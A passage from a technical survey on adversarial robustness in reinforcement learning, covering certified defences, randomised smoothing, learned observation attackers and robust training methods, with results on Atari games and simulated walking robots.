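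The agents trained with bounds had certificates for every action in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% of actions in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. The agents trained by search had none in any of the four games, although the attack never made them lose a point in Pong. A missing certificate therefore doesn't show that an action is vulnerable. In RoadRunner, the agent trained with bounds scored about 44,700 with or without an attack, even though more than half of its actions lacked a certificate.

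If every action in a run has a certificate, the certificates also protect the return. The attacker can't change the first action, so the game reaches the same second state, where the attacker can't change the action either, and so on to the end. This argument fails if even one action lacks a certificate. A BankHeist run of 1,000 decisions would have about 16 such actions. If the attacker can choose between two actions at each of them, there are already $2^{16}=65{,}536$ possible runs, and each may pass through other states where the action has no certificate. Zhang and colleagues concluded that certifying the return was infeasible for most tasks.

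### A floor under the whole episode

Two papers from 2021 showed how to certify the return by adding random noise to what the agent sees. This technique, randomised smoothing, also comes from image classification, where a classifier labels many noisy copies of a picture and gives the most common answer. If an attacker changes the pixels slightly, the distribution of noisy copies shifts by the same amount and still overlaps most of the original distribution, so the share of copies with a given answer can't change much.

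For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the exact rule is that an outcome with probability $p$ keeps a probability of at least

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{b}{\sigma}\Big)$$

after a shift of length $b$. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. To see where the rule comes from, suppose the outcome happens whenever the noise in one direction is below $1.28\sigma$, which has probability 0.9. A shift of $\sigma$ in that direction leaves room for only $0.28\sigma$, and the probability falls to 0.61. No other outcome with probability 0.9 can lose more.

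Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, applied this to the value of each action. They average the network's Q-values over noisy copies of the frame and rescale them to lie between 0 and 1. If the two best actions then have values $q_1$ and $q_2$, no perturbation shorter than

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\big)$$

can change the chosen action. With $\sigma=0.1$, $q_1=0.8$ and $q_2=0.6$, this radius is 0.029, enough to cover a change of seven brightness levels in a single pixel. But changing all 28,224 inputs by one level has length $168/255\approx0.66$, more than twenty times the radius. More noise enlarges the radius for given values, but it also brings the values of the actions closer together. The certificate relies on estimates as well, since nobody knows the full range of a network's Q-values in advance. Wu and colleagues estimate the range from a sample of states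 and clip the network's output to it.

To certify returns as well as actions, Wu and colleagues searched through the actions an attacker could force at each step and the runs that would follow. They used their certificates to compare nine robust training methods. RADIAL, which trains with computed bounds, performed best in Freeway. In Pong, the certified radius rose and fell in a regular cycle, so an attacker would gain by waiting until the radius is small.

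Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the search by smoothing the entire episode. The agent adds fresh noise to every observation before acting, and the attacker's perturbations, taken together as one vector, can have length at most $b$. The certified outcome is an event such as "the return is at least 20", so individual actions may change as long as the total reward stays high.

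The proof for classifiers doesn't carry over directly, because an attacker in a game can adapt. Suppose it watches how the agent reacts to the first frame and infers whether the noise there was positive or negative. It then shifts the second frame's pixel values in one of two opposite directions, depending on that sign. This splits the joint distribution of the two frames' noise in half and moves the halves apart, but the classifier proof covers only a single shift of the whole distribution.

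Kumar and colleagues prove that the formula still holds. They show first that an attacker gains nothing by randomizing, and then that no adaptive attacker can make an outcome less likely than the formula gives for an attacker who uses the whole budget on one pixel of the first frame. That attack is a single shift, so the earlier calculation applies. The proof makes no assumptions about the game or the network, and it covers agents that use memory.

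Adding up the floors for successive thresholds gives a lower bound on the expected return. Suppose a noisy agent always earns 0, 10 or 20, with a return of at least 10 in 99% of its games and 20 in 80%. Its average is $10\times0.99+10\times0.80=17.9$. If the attacker's budget equals $\sigma$, the two probabilities can fall to 0.908 and 0.437, which gives a floor of 13.4 on the average. In practice the agent has to play many noisy games to estimate the probabilities, so the floor holds with high confidence instead of certainty.

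In Pong and in Cartpole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, Kumar and colleagues guaranteed lower bounds on defended agents' scores that were higher than undefended agents' average scores under a practical attack. The guarantee can therefore be useful even though it is low.

### The size of attack that each certificate covers

In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) train agents specifically to have high certified returns. Their method widens the gap between the values of the two best actions and uses a second network as a reference to keep the widening from inflating the values. On Cartpole, it doubled the certified return at some budgets. The gains in Pong, Freeway and BankHeist were smaller, and training for Pong took 28 GPU hours instead of 13.

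Even so, these floors cover much weaker attacks than the tests at $1/255$. Wang and colleagues measure the return in a short version of Pong by the share of games won, which is about 0.9 without noise or attack. They add noise with a standard deviation of up to 25.5 brightness levels. Changing every pixel of one 84-by-84 frame by one level has a length of $\sqrt{84^2}=84$ levels. For an agent that wins 90% of its noisy games, the formula then gives a floor of

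$$\Phi\Big(1.28-\frac{84}{25.5}\Big)\approx0.02.$$

An attack on a single frame thus uses up almost the whole guarantee. The action certificates for Pong guarantee the full score even if the attacker makes the same change on every frame. But they do not cover an attacker who changes one pixel by 20 levels, which the smoothing budget allows.

The floors are also lower than the returns that agents achieve in tests. Wang and colleagues give two reasons. A floor has to hold against the worst possible attack, and the attacks in their tests start using their budget at the first step instead of saving it for the most damaging moments. The proof by Kumar and colleagues provides a third reason. In the game that reaches their floor, the outcome depends entirely on one pixel of the first frame, and no real game is like that.

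Few papers quantify the gap between certified and measured robustness. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* reports that, in conversations with language models, the measured probabilities of staying safe are 0.19 to 0.30 above the certified ones. The gap can be much wider when the certified lower bound is a product of single-step guarantees, since a guarantee of 0.95 per step gives only 0.36 over 20 steps.

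### Floors for agents that avoid risk

The results so far concern the average return. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, from September 2026, instead certifies a measure that counts bad runs more heavily. For a return $G$ and a negative number $\beta$, it is

$$\frac1\beta\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big]\approx\mathbb{E}[G]+\frac\beta2\mathrm{Var}[G].$$

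A return of 0 or 1 with equal probability has an average of 0.5 but scores only 0.43 at $\beta=-0.6$.

The agent again adds Gaussian noise to its observations. An attack changes the probabilities of whole runs, and the set of probability distributions that an attacker can produce is too complicated to search. The paper replaces it with a larger and simpler set, containing every distribution within a certain distance of the unattacked one. The worst case over a larger set can only be lower, so it is still a valid floor. If the absolute values of all perturbations add up to at most $\epsilon$, the total variation distance is at most

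$$2\Phi\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\Big)-1.$$

The minimisation then becomes a problem with two unknown numbers, which a computer can solve using runs without an attacker.

The derivation assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation, although the budget is meant to cover all of them. For this distance, the result of Kumar and colleagues shows that the bound also holds when the attacker perturbs later observations. It limits how far an adaptive attacker can lower the probability of any outcome, and the largest possible drop, the maximum of $p-\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\epsilon/\sigma)$ over $p$, equals the expression from the derivation.

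The tests used noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, 0.2 in CartPole, and 0.5 in a problem where a machine wears out until someone repairs it. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher floors than those trained on the average return, especially at large budgets. This held even when the floor was for the average return. But too much caution lowered the floors in Lunar Lander, where they rose as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8.

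The machine example shows why some caution helps. Maintenance costs 2, or 5 once the machine has reached the last stage of wear. The best policy is to repair once wear reaches a certain level, and a risk-averse agent sets this level lower. Small errors in the reported wear then change its decision less often. An extremely cautious agent, however, makes repairs it doesn't need.

For Lunar Lander, the budgets went up to 1. With noise of only 0.05, the distance exceeds 0.95 at a budget of 0.2, so the hypothetical attacker can move almost all the probability to the worst runs. Over most of the range, the floor therefore depends almost entirely on how badly the agent's worst unattacked runs go. This may be another reason risk-averse training raises the floor. The paper does not attack the agents, so the gap between its floors and the returns under real attacks is unknown.

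### Robust Atari agents in 2025 and 2026

Pong no longer separates robust methods well when the adversary can change each pixel by only one brightness level. In a 2025 comparison by Li and colleagues, every robust agent kept its score of 21 under two attacks. BankHeist separates the methods slightly better. The last column gives the share of actions with a certificate.

| Agent | No attack | Ten-step attack | MinBest attack | Certified actions |
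|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard DQN | 1,317 | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| SA-DQN, search | 1,249 | 966 | 1,118 | 0% |
| CAR-DQN, search | 1,307 | 1,243 | 1,243 | 0% |
| SA-DQN, bounds | 1,236 | 1,232 | 1,232 | 99.1% |
| WocaR-DQN, bounds | 1,315 | 1,312 | 1,312 | 98.7% |
| RADIAL-DQN, bounds | 1,342 | 1,342 | 1,342 | 98.2% |

All three agents trained with bounds lose almost none of their score under attack, so there is little left to gain at this budget. RADIAL, which dates from 2020 like SA-DQN, has the highest score under attack in this table. Larger perturbations are still difficult, as CAR-DQN's losses in RoadRunner at five levels showed.

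MinBest does more damage than the ten-step attack to the standard agent, but less to SA-DQN trained by search. A score under one attack is therefore only an upper limit on what the agent would score against the best attacker. Certificates avoid this problem, but they don't measure score. In Pong, RADIAL has certificates for 89.8% of its actions and SA-DQN for all of them, though both win every point.

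Results are even harder to compare across papers. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) say in *RoAd-RL* that most studies use their own code, budgets and measures, and that the field has no widely used benchmark. They offer a common library and test 192 combinations of attack and defence on Lunar Lander and a highway driving task, but not on Atari. Some common defences lowered the return more than the attacks did. Averaging the last three observations worked consistently well, but the library computes its gradient attacks against the network alone, and an attacker who knew about the averaging could target the average instead.

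The standard Atari attacks have a similar limitation, since they try to change the current action without accounting for how much the change will reduce the agent's score. A more sophisticated attacker could do no better against an agent with a certificate for every action. But in RoadRunner, where SA-DQN has certificates for fewer than half of its actions, an attacker that plans ahead might lower the score.

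## Simulated walking robots: attackers that learn

Planning ahead should help an attacker most against a walking robot, because one bad step rarely ends a run but a well-chosen series of bad steps can tip the robot over. Researchers usually test this on robots simulated in MuJoCo, a physics engine. At every time step, the agent receives joint angles, speeds and similar readings, and chooses how hard each motor pushes. Hopper has one leg and 11 readings, Walker2d has two legs and 17 readings, and Ant has four legs and 111 readings. HalfCheetah is a flat two-legged runner with 17 readings, and Humanoid, which also has arms, has 376. Most of the reward is for moving forward, so a robot that walks backwards can finish with a negative return.

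Angles and speeds have different units, so the perturbation budget applies to readings rescaled to a standard deviation of about 1. The usual budgets are 0.075 for Hopper and Humanoid, 0.05 for Walker2d, and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant. In Hopper, the adversary can therefore shift each reading by up to 7.5% of that reading's standard deviation at every step.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues ran five attacks on agents trained with PPO. Each cell below gives the average return without an attack, then the lowest average under any of the five.

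| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard PPO | 3,168 / 733 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| PPO, attacked in half of the training steps | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
| SA-PPO, search | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

SA-PPO adds a penalty for changed actions, which also protected the Pong agents. It roughly doubled Hopper's return under attack. On Humanoid, it did better under attack than the standard agent did with no attack, perhaps because a smoother policy is easier to learn with 376 inputs.

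Training under attack made the agents worse, as it had in the Atari games, and they could barely walk even without an attack. The attack was poorly suited to training because it was designed to find readings that the agent's own network rated as a bad situation, and such readings don't necessarily lead to a bad action.

Random noise within the same budget lowered the standard Hopper's return only to 2,915, so a robot can perform well with noisy sensors and still fail against an adversary.

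### An adversary trained by reinforcement learning

The strongest of the 2020 attacks, robust Sarsa, first learns how much return each action brings if the agent follows its usual policy afterwards. It then looks for a false report that makes the agent choose a low-value action. Because the learned values assume no further attacks, it can miss a harmful sequence of false reports that each do little harm alone.

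The best attack on a fixed memoryless agent is the solution to an ordinary MDP, as the three-state problem showed. Zhang and colleagues used this in 2021 to train an attacker by reinforcement learning. The attacker is a neural network that receives the true state and outputs a change to each reading, which the program clips to the budget. The agent acts on the altered readings, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's. PPO improves the attacker over many runs. Training the attacker requires observing the agent's actions, but not access to its network.

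On Ant, robust Sarsa cut a standard agent's return from 5,687 to 268, at which point the robot had more or less stopped. The learned attacker cut it to −872 by making the robot walk the wrong way. Agents trained with the 2020 penalty (SA-PPO) also did worse than earlier tests had suggested. Their return was 3,808 on Walker2d and 3,412 on Ant under robust Sarsa, but 2,908 and 2,511 under the learned attacker. The drops were small on HalfCheetah, from 3,283 to 3,028, and on Hopper, from 1,130 to 1,076.

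### Training the agent and the adversary in turn

A penalty on changed actions makes the network less sensitive, but the policy can still be risky. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two agents that walk home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both may react equally little to a false observation, but a slight deviation kills only the one near the bomb. On Hopper, Zhang and colleagues tried increasing the weight of the penalty, but the resulting agents never matched those they had trained against a learned adversary. At the highest weight, the return without an attack fell to 1,436.

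Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) trains the agent and the attacker in turn. The agent trains against the current attacker, then the attacker trains against the agent's new policy. Both start from scratch, so the attacker is weak while the agent is still learning to walk.

They also gave some agents an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a summary of past readings and actions from step to step. Such an agent can in principle detect a reading that doesn't fit its last movement. The table gives the lowest average return under six types of attack, including the learned one. For each method, Zhang and colleagues trained at least 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness.

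| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| PPO, recurrent | 784 | 1,259 | −886 | −513 |
| SA-PPO | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
| ATLA | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 | 33 |
| ATLA, recurrent | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 | 716 |
| ATLA, recurrent, with penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 3,765 |

Memory did little for agents trained without an adversary, but it clearly helped agents trained with ATLA on Walker2d and Ant. The gain of 315 on HalfCheetah is small enough to be noise, since returns varied by 1,500 to 2,100 between episodes and each average covers only 50 episodes. The penalty made the largest difference on Ant, where the attacker can alter 111 readings and so has many ways to exploit a sensitive network.

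The recurrent agents' scores may overstate their robustness. The published algorithm gives the attacker only the current state, but the strongest attacker would also track the agent's memory.

Alternating training is also not guaranteed to converge. In the two-step game, the players' best replies to each other formed a cycle, and the same can happen when two networks take turns training.

### Choosing the harmful action first

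The learned attacker has a hard task when there are many readings. On Ant, it must find 111 numbers at every step, and most combinations hardly affect the robot. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, split the task in two. A "director" learns by reinforcement learning which action would hurt the agent most in the long run. An "actor", which doesn't learn, then searches the report set for the readings that bring the agent's action closest to this target:

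$$\min_{r\in B(s)}\ \lVert \pi(r)-\hat a\rVert .$$

Here $\hat a$ is the director's target and $\pi(r)$ is the action the agent takes on report $r$. Ant has eight motors, so the director chooses 8 numbers instead of 111. For finite problems, Sun and colleagues prove that if the actor finds the best report for every target, the best director produces an optimal attack. But the actor needs access to the agent's network to compute gradients.

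The advantage is clearest in video games, because there the original end-to-end attacker has to output an entire image. Sun and colleagues attacked a standard Pong agent with a budget of 0.0002, about a twentieth of one brightness level. The end-to-end attacker left the agent's score at 20, while their method, PA-AD, reduced it to −21. PA-AD also does more damage to robust game agents. In Liang and colleagues' 2022 tests on BankHeist, with a budget of three brightness levels, SA-DQN scored 1,176 under the ten-step gradient attack but 489 under PA-AD.

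Among the walking robots, the results were worst on Ant. The SA-PPO agent scored 2,511 under the 2021 attacker but −1,296 under PA-AD, and the best ATLA agent's score fell from 3,765 to 220. Sun and colleagues then used PA-AD as the attacker in alternating training. The resulting agents, called PA-ATLA, scored 2,986 on Ant under PA-AD.

### Worst-case-aware training without an attacker

Training an attacker alongside the agent roughly doubles the experience needed. Liang and colleagues avoid this in WocaR, short for worst-case-aware robust RL. It estimates the damage from experience the agent has already collected. Let $A_{\text{adv}}(s)$ be the set of actions that some report in $B(s)$ would make the agent choose. Their operator is

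$$(\underline{\mathcal T}Q)(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\min_{a'\in A_{\text{adv}}(s')}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

If false reports at the next state could lead the agent to take actions worth 10, 7 or 4, the update uses 4. This is the earlier worst-case Bellman operator for a fixed policy, except that it takes the minimum over the actions an adversary can cause instead of over the adversary's reports. It converges in the same way.

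In practice, a second network learns these values, and training favours actions that score well on both these and the ordinary values. WocaR also keeps a penalty on changed actions and weights it more heavily in states where the best and worst actions differ most in value. In Pong, these are states where the ball is close to the paddle.

Finding $A_{\text{adv}}(s)$ exactly takes too much computation, so the program computes a lower and an upper limit for each motor. The set of actions within these limits is usually larger than $A_{\text{adv}}(s)$. If one false report makes the left motor push at 0.8 and the right at 0.2, and another does the reverse, the limits also allow 0.8 on both, which may not be possible under any report. The extra actions can only lower the estimate.

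WocaR needed half as many training steps as ATLA on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and three quarters as many on Ant. On Walker2d, Liang and colleagues report that WocaR's worst-case return was 20% higher than PA-ATLA's. The WocaR robot kept its body low, while the PA-ATLA robot hopped on one leg, which they take as a sign that it had adapted to one particular attacker.

The next table compares the methods at the same budgets. Each cell gives the return under the 2021 attacker, then under PA-AD. The first four rows come from Sun and colleagues, whose ATLA agent is the recurrent version with the penalty. The last two come from *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, which trained 17 agents per method and reports medians.

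| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard PPO | 636 / 160 | 1,086 / 804 | −660 / −356 | −872 / −2,580 |
| SA-PPO | 1,076 / 856 | 2,908 / 1,042 | 3,028 / 2,512 | 2,511 / −1,296 |
| ATLA | 1,772 / 1,232 | 3,663 / 1,224 | 5,058 / 2,576 | 3,765 / 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,529 / 2,521 | 3,450 / 2,248 | 4,872 / 3,840 | 3,694 / 2,986 |
| SA-PPO, retrained | 1,476 / 1,286 | 3,356 / 997 | 1,443 / 1,551 | 4,227 / 2,355 |
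| WocaR | 1,452 / 2,124 | 2,385 / 1,064 | 2,270 / 2,498 | 1,868 / 1,830 |

The two SA-PPO rows differ by more than 3,600 on Ant under PA-AD, although the method and the budget are the same. Random variation in training, settings and the quality of the trained attacker can therefore affect results more than the choice of method, so only rows from the same source are safe to compare. In the 2025 tests, WocaR beat SA-PPO on HalfCheetah but lost to it on Ant, so those tests don't confirm the general lead that Liang and colleagues found for WocaR.

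### Why a measured worst case is too optimistic

If $N$ is the set of attacks that someone has tried on a policy $\pi$, then

$$\min_{\nu\in N}V(\pi,\nu)\ \ge\ \min_{\nu}V(\pi,\nu).$$

A policy's guaranteed reward is what it earns under the worst possible attack. The reward measured under the attacks tested is only an upper bound on that guarantee, apart from sampling error. For example, the measured worst case for the SA-PPO agent on Ant fell from 3,412 to 2,511 and then to −1,296 between 2020 and 2021, while the agent itself stayed the same.

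These attacks are called "optimal" because a perfect solution to the attacker's problem would provably be the worst possible attack, but a network trained on a limited number of runs may fall well short of that solution. PA-AD and the 2021 attacker have the same optimum in theory, yet each beats the other on some agents. On Hopper, PA-ATLA scored 2,521 under PA-AD, the attack it had trained against, but only 1,529 under the 2021 attacker. If Sun and colleagues had tested it only with PA-AD, it would have looked about 1,000 points more robust.

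Some agents may also score well because attacks on them are hard to find. A gradient search misses a harmful corrupted observation if the gradients don't lead toward it.

WocaR's estimate approaches the guaranteed value from below, because it takes the worst case over a set of actions that is too large. It isn't a certificate, because the values come from a network that can be wrong, and on robots the 50-step gradient search for the worst action may miss it. In tests on Walker2d and Ant, the estimates rose and fell with the returns under PA-AD, but on a different scale, so they don't give a minimum return. The smoothing methods tested on Pong do give true lower bounds, though for much weaker attacks.

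### Robust policies that walk badly

Robust training often makes agents worse at their ordinary task. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* examines whether this is unavoidable by comparing standard training, which maximises $V(\pi)$, with direct max-min training, which uses policy gradients to maximise $\min_\nu V(\pi,\nu)$. Each cell gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under six attacks.

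| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Max-min | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| SA-PPO | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| WocaR | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
| BARPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

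Max-min training produced an Ant agent that loses only 3% of its return under attack, but its return without an attack is less than a third of the standard agent's.

According to the paper, the problem lies in how training searches for a policy. Gradient methods make small improvements until no small change helps, so they can stop at a policy far worse than the best one. The strongest adversary makes this worse because it sharply lowers the score of every fragile policy, and a path from a poor robust policy to a good one may then lead through policies that score even lower. In an example with only two states and two actions, training got stuck at a poor policy from about a third of the starting points.

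BARPO, the paper's remedy, trains against a weaker adversary, which picks the false observation that most changes the agent's action probabilities, whether or not the change lowers the reward. BARPO also mixes in some standard training. Compared with max-min training, BARPO without this mixture still raised the ordinary return by 75% to 156%. It also raised the worst measured return by 4% on Hopper and by 61% to 209% on the other robots.

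This is good evidence that the search is at fault. Max-min training aims for the highest worst-case return, and BARPO found policies with a higher one on all four robots, so max-min training had missed its own target. (The related PPO method by Li and colleagues from 2025, described with the three-state problem, reported worst-case returns higher still on all four, but the comparison leaves it out.)

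The paper's stronger claim, that the two goals coincide in theory, relies on the intrinsic state-adversarial MDP, in which no allowed report changes the best action. This assumption is doubtful for robots. When the best motor torque varies smoothly with the joint angles, nearly every false angle changes it slightly, except where the motor is already at its limit. Some of the loss may therefore be unavoidable, and these experiments can't show how much.

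A similar trade-off appears in safe control, where an agent must earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost low. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, tested defended controllers of simulated cars and drones. The cost is the number of steps, out of 300, in which the vehicle breaks a limit on its position or speed. An attack raised the cost to 97 for an undefended car driving in a circle. Three versions of the penalty on changed actions reduced this to 56, 31 and 0.8.

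The penalty also reduced performance when there was no attack. On a task where a drone flies along a corridor, the return without an attack fell from 1,137 to 553 for one regularised controller and to nearly zero for another. Adversarial training was less reliable. It lowered the car's cost to between 65 and 72 but raised the drone's from 66 to between 108 and 259. Against random noise, the same defence had looked excellent on the car, with a cost of at most 15 compared with 48. Fan and colleagues tested only one controller per task and defence, so the exact figures may be partly due to chance.

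A simpler precaution, learning to drive more slowly, worked well on another driving task at budgets up to 0.10. The cars broke no limits, though their return was 721 to 794 instead of 853. At a budget of 0.20, however, their cost was between 29 and 68.

### Attacks that leave part of the return within reach

BARPO's success suggests that the strongest adversary may be a bad one to train against. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from large errors on open ground, but if the adversary hides the agent's position on the bridge, the agent may never get across and so never learn what lies beyond. A fixed attack budget that is small enough to let the agent cross is too small to challenge it on open ground.

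Their solution limits the harm instead of the size of the perturbation. Let $Q_0(s,a)$ be the best achievable return after action $a$ in state $s$ without an attack, and $Q_w(s,a)$ the best achievable return under the worst attack. For an attack $\xi$, let $Q_\xi(s,a)$ be what an agent adapted to that attack could earn. The attack preserves a share $\alpha$ of the reward if, for every state and action,

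$$Q_\xi(s,a)\ \ge\ Q_w(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[Q_0(s,a)-Q_w(s,a)\big].$$

With $Q_0=100$, $Q_w=20$ and $\alpha=0.6$, a return of at least 68 must remain possible.

The definition protects the reward an agent could learn to earn, which may be much more than it earns now. On the ring road, a shuttle that trusts its receiver earns nothing if the adversary always shows the next stop. This adversary still satisfies the condition, even for $\alpha=1$, because a shuttle that knows the adversary's rule earns 10.

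The choice of $\alpha$ also affects how cautious the agent becomes. Suppose the attack lowers every value exactly to its limit, $(1-\alpha)Q_w+\alpha Q_0$. A detour round the bridge is then worthwhile if it raises the worst-case return by more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the amount it lowers the ordinary return. For $\alpha=0.6$ the factor is 1.5, so a detour that lowers the ordinary return by 10 must raise the worst-case return by more than 15. If the allowed attacks are so strong that the worst case is equally bad everywhere, no detour improves it and the agent keeps its ordinary route.

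These values can't be computed exactly for a robot, so Schott and colleagues train a network to predict the return of a slightly older copy of the agent under each attack strength. In each state, the program tries 40 strengths and finds the largest that keeps the predicted return above the limit. It then draws a random strength, usually below this one. An ordinary gradient attack determines the direction in which the observation is changed.

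They fine-tuned a HalfCheetah agent in this way for 30 million steps. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength were robust mainly at that strength. Agents trained at random strengths did better over the whole range, but the agent with $\alpha=0.6$ beat them at every strength tested and without an attack.

These results cover one robot, with three training runs per setting, and the gradient attacks used don't learn. The budget limits the total length of the perturbation rather than the change to each reading, so the returns aren't comparable with those in the tables. A test with PA-AD would show whether the milder training also protects against an attacker that plans ahead.

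### Perturbations that change slowly

The standard budget lets the adversary push a reading up at one step and down at the next. Real errors, such as those of a badly calibrated sensor, tend to persist. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, study adversaries whose perturbations depend on each other over time. If $\delta_t=r_t-s_t$ is the error at step $t$, a simple constraint of this kind is

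$$\lVert\delta_t\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon,\qquad \lVert\delta_t-\delta_{t-1}\rVert_\infty\le\bar\epsilon .$$

With Hopper's budget of 0.075 and $\bar\epsilon=0.015$, the adversary needs ten steps to move an error from one extreme to the other.

The second condition only restricts the adversary, so it can't lower the value that a policy guarantees. But an agent can do badly if it has trained only against rapidly changing errors, because a steady push in one direction may be new to it. The adversary must also remember its last perturbation, which an agent with memory can try to infer. The paper treats the problem as a zero-sum game with partial observation, and its method, GRAD, looks for an approximate equilibrium. On continuous control tasks, GRAD was more robust than earlier methods against attacks with and without the time constraint.

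Slowly changing errors are a particular problem for defences that average recent readings, since the average of three nearly equal errors is about as large as each of them. Averaging did well overall in the June 2026 benchmark by Mohan and colleagues, but it can make things worse even against ordinary attacks. They score agents by their return over a range of budgets, divided by the return without an attack or defence. For an agent with continuous actions on Lunar Lander, averaging raised the score under a ten-step gradient attack from 0.59 to 0.75. On the highway task, the same attack did no harm to an agent of the same type, but averaging cut its score from 1.00 to 0.53. Averaging makes the agent react partly to where the other cars were a moment ago, which can be worse than reacting to slightly wrong readings.

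### Reports that must look normal

An adversary may also want to avoid notice. *Illusory Attacks* (2022) replaces the limit on size with one on detectability, so that even very large changes are allowed if they look statistically normal. In its strictest form, the requirement is that

$$\Pr\nolimits_\nu(r_0,a_0,r_1,a_1,\dots)=\Pr\nolimits_0(r_0,a_0,r_1,a_1,\dots),$$

where the left side is the probability of a history under the attack and the right side its probability without one. No test on the history can then reveal the attack, however long the agent watches. A looser version allows a small statistical distance between the two sides. The paper finds that attackers can learn to be hard to detect or even undetectable.

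The adversary on the ring road who tossed one coin before the run meets the strict condition, and still halved the shuttle's return.

A walking robot is harder to deceive in this way, because its readings have to agree with each other and with its own movements. If the adversary alters angles and speeds separately, a joint's reported speed no longer matches the change in its reported angle. An agent can detect this mismatch only if it has the memory to compare one step's angle with the next and has learned in training what to look for.

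## A grid world and video games: learning to infer the true state

An agent with a camera can't compute its exact belief, as the agent in the two-step game could, because there are too many possible images. Two methods from 2024 replace the exact calculation with a learned or assumed one. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning Against Adversarial State Perturbations*, infer a set of possible states and choose the action with the best worst case over that set. (This is not the Sun of PA-AD, the attack on walking robots.) Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Probabilistic Perspectives on Error Minimization in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, later retitled *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, guess which true states the attacker would have disguised as the current observation, and train the agent to avoid behaviour that would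 be harmful in those states.

### One decision with three candidate states

Suppose an agent walks along a row of numbered cells, and the adversary can shift its reported position by at most one cell. The first report is 3, so the agent is in cell 2, 3 or 4. It then steps right, to cell 3, 4 or 5. The next report is 5, which by itself would be consistent with cells 4, 5 and 6.

The agent can now go up or left. Going up leads to gold from cells 4 and 5, but to a bomb from cell 6. Going left is a longer, safe route to the gold. Gold is worth 200, the bomb −50 and each step −1, as in Sun and Zheng's grid world, and the returns are:

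| True cell | Up | Left |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4 | 190 | 181 |
| 5 | 189 | 180 |
| 6 | −51 | 179 |

If the agent uses only the latest report, the worst cases are −51 for going up and 179 for going left, so it goes left. But it can't have reached cell 6 in one step. With that cell ruled out, the worst cases are 189 for going up and 180 for going left, so it goes up.

In general, let $M_t$ be the set of states the agent could be in. After action $a_t$ and report $r_{t+1}$, the new set is

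$$M_{t+1}=\{s':\ p(s'|s,a_t)>0\text{ for some }s\in M_t\}\ \cap\ \{s':\ r_{t+1}\in B(s')\},$$

and the agent picks

$$\arg\max_a\min_{s\in M_{t+1}}Q(s,a).$$

This is the set update from minimax control, so unlike a belief, it doesn't depend on the adversary's rule. An agent that assigned a probability to each cell would go up whenever the probability of cell 6 was below about 3.8%.

The method compares only single actions, so it would never find the shuttle's coin toss, which guarantees more than any one manoeuvre.

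### Values that allow for future attacks

The values $Q(s,a)$ must also account for later false reports. Sun and Zheng learn them in a simulator where the agent can see the true states and rewards during training. After each step, a simulated attacker chooses the report that leads the agent to the worst action in the true next state. The agent applies its pessimistic rule to that report, and the update uses the value of the resulting action in the true next state.

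As with the operator behind CAR-DQN, repeating this update need not converge. Sun and Zheng give an example in which two sets of values start 10 apart and end up $11\gamma$ apart after one update, or 10.89 for $\gamma=0.99$. They can still bound how far the value under attack eventually falls below the best value without an attack:

$$\text{loss}\le\frac{1+\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot2\epsilon\gamma\Big(l_r+l_p|S|\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

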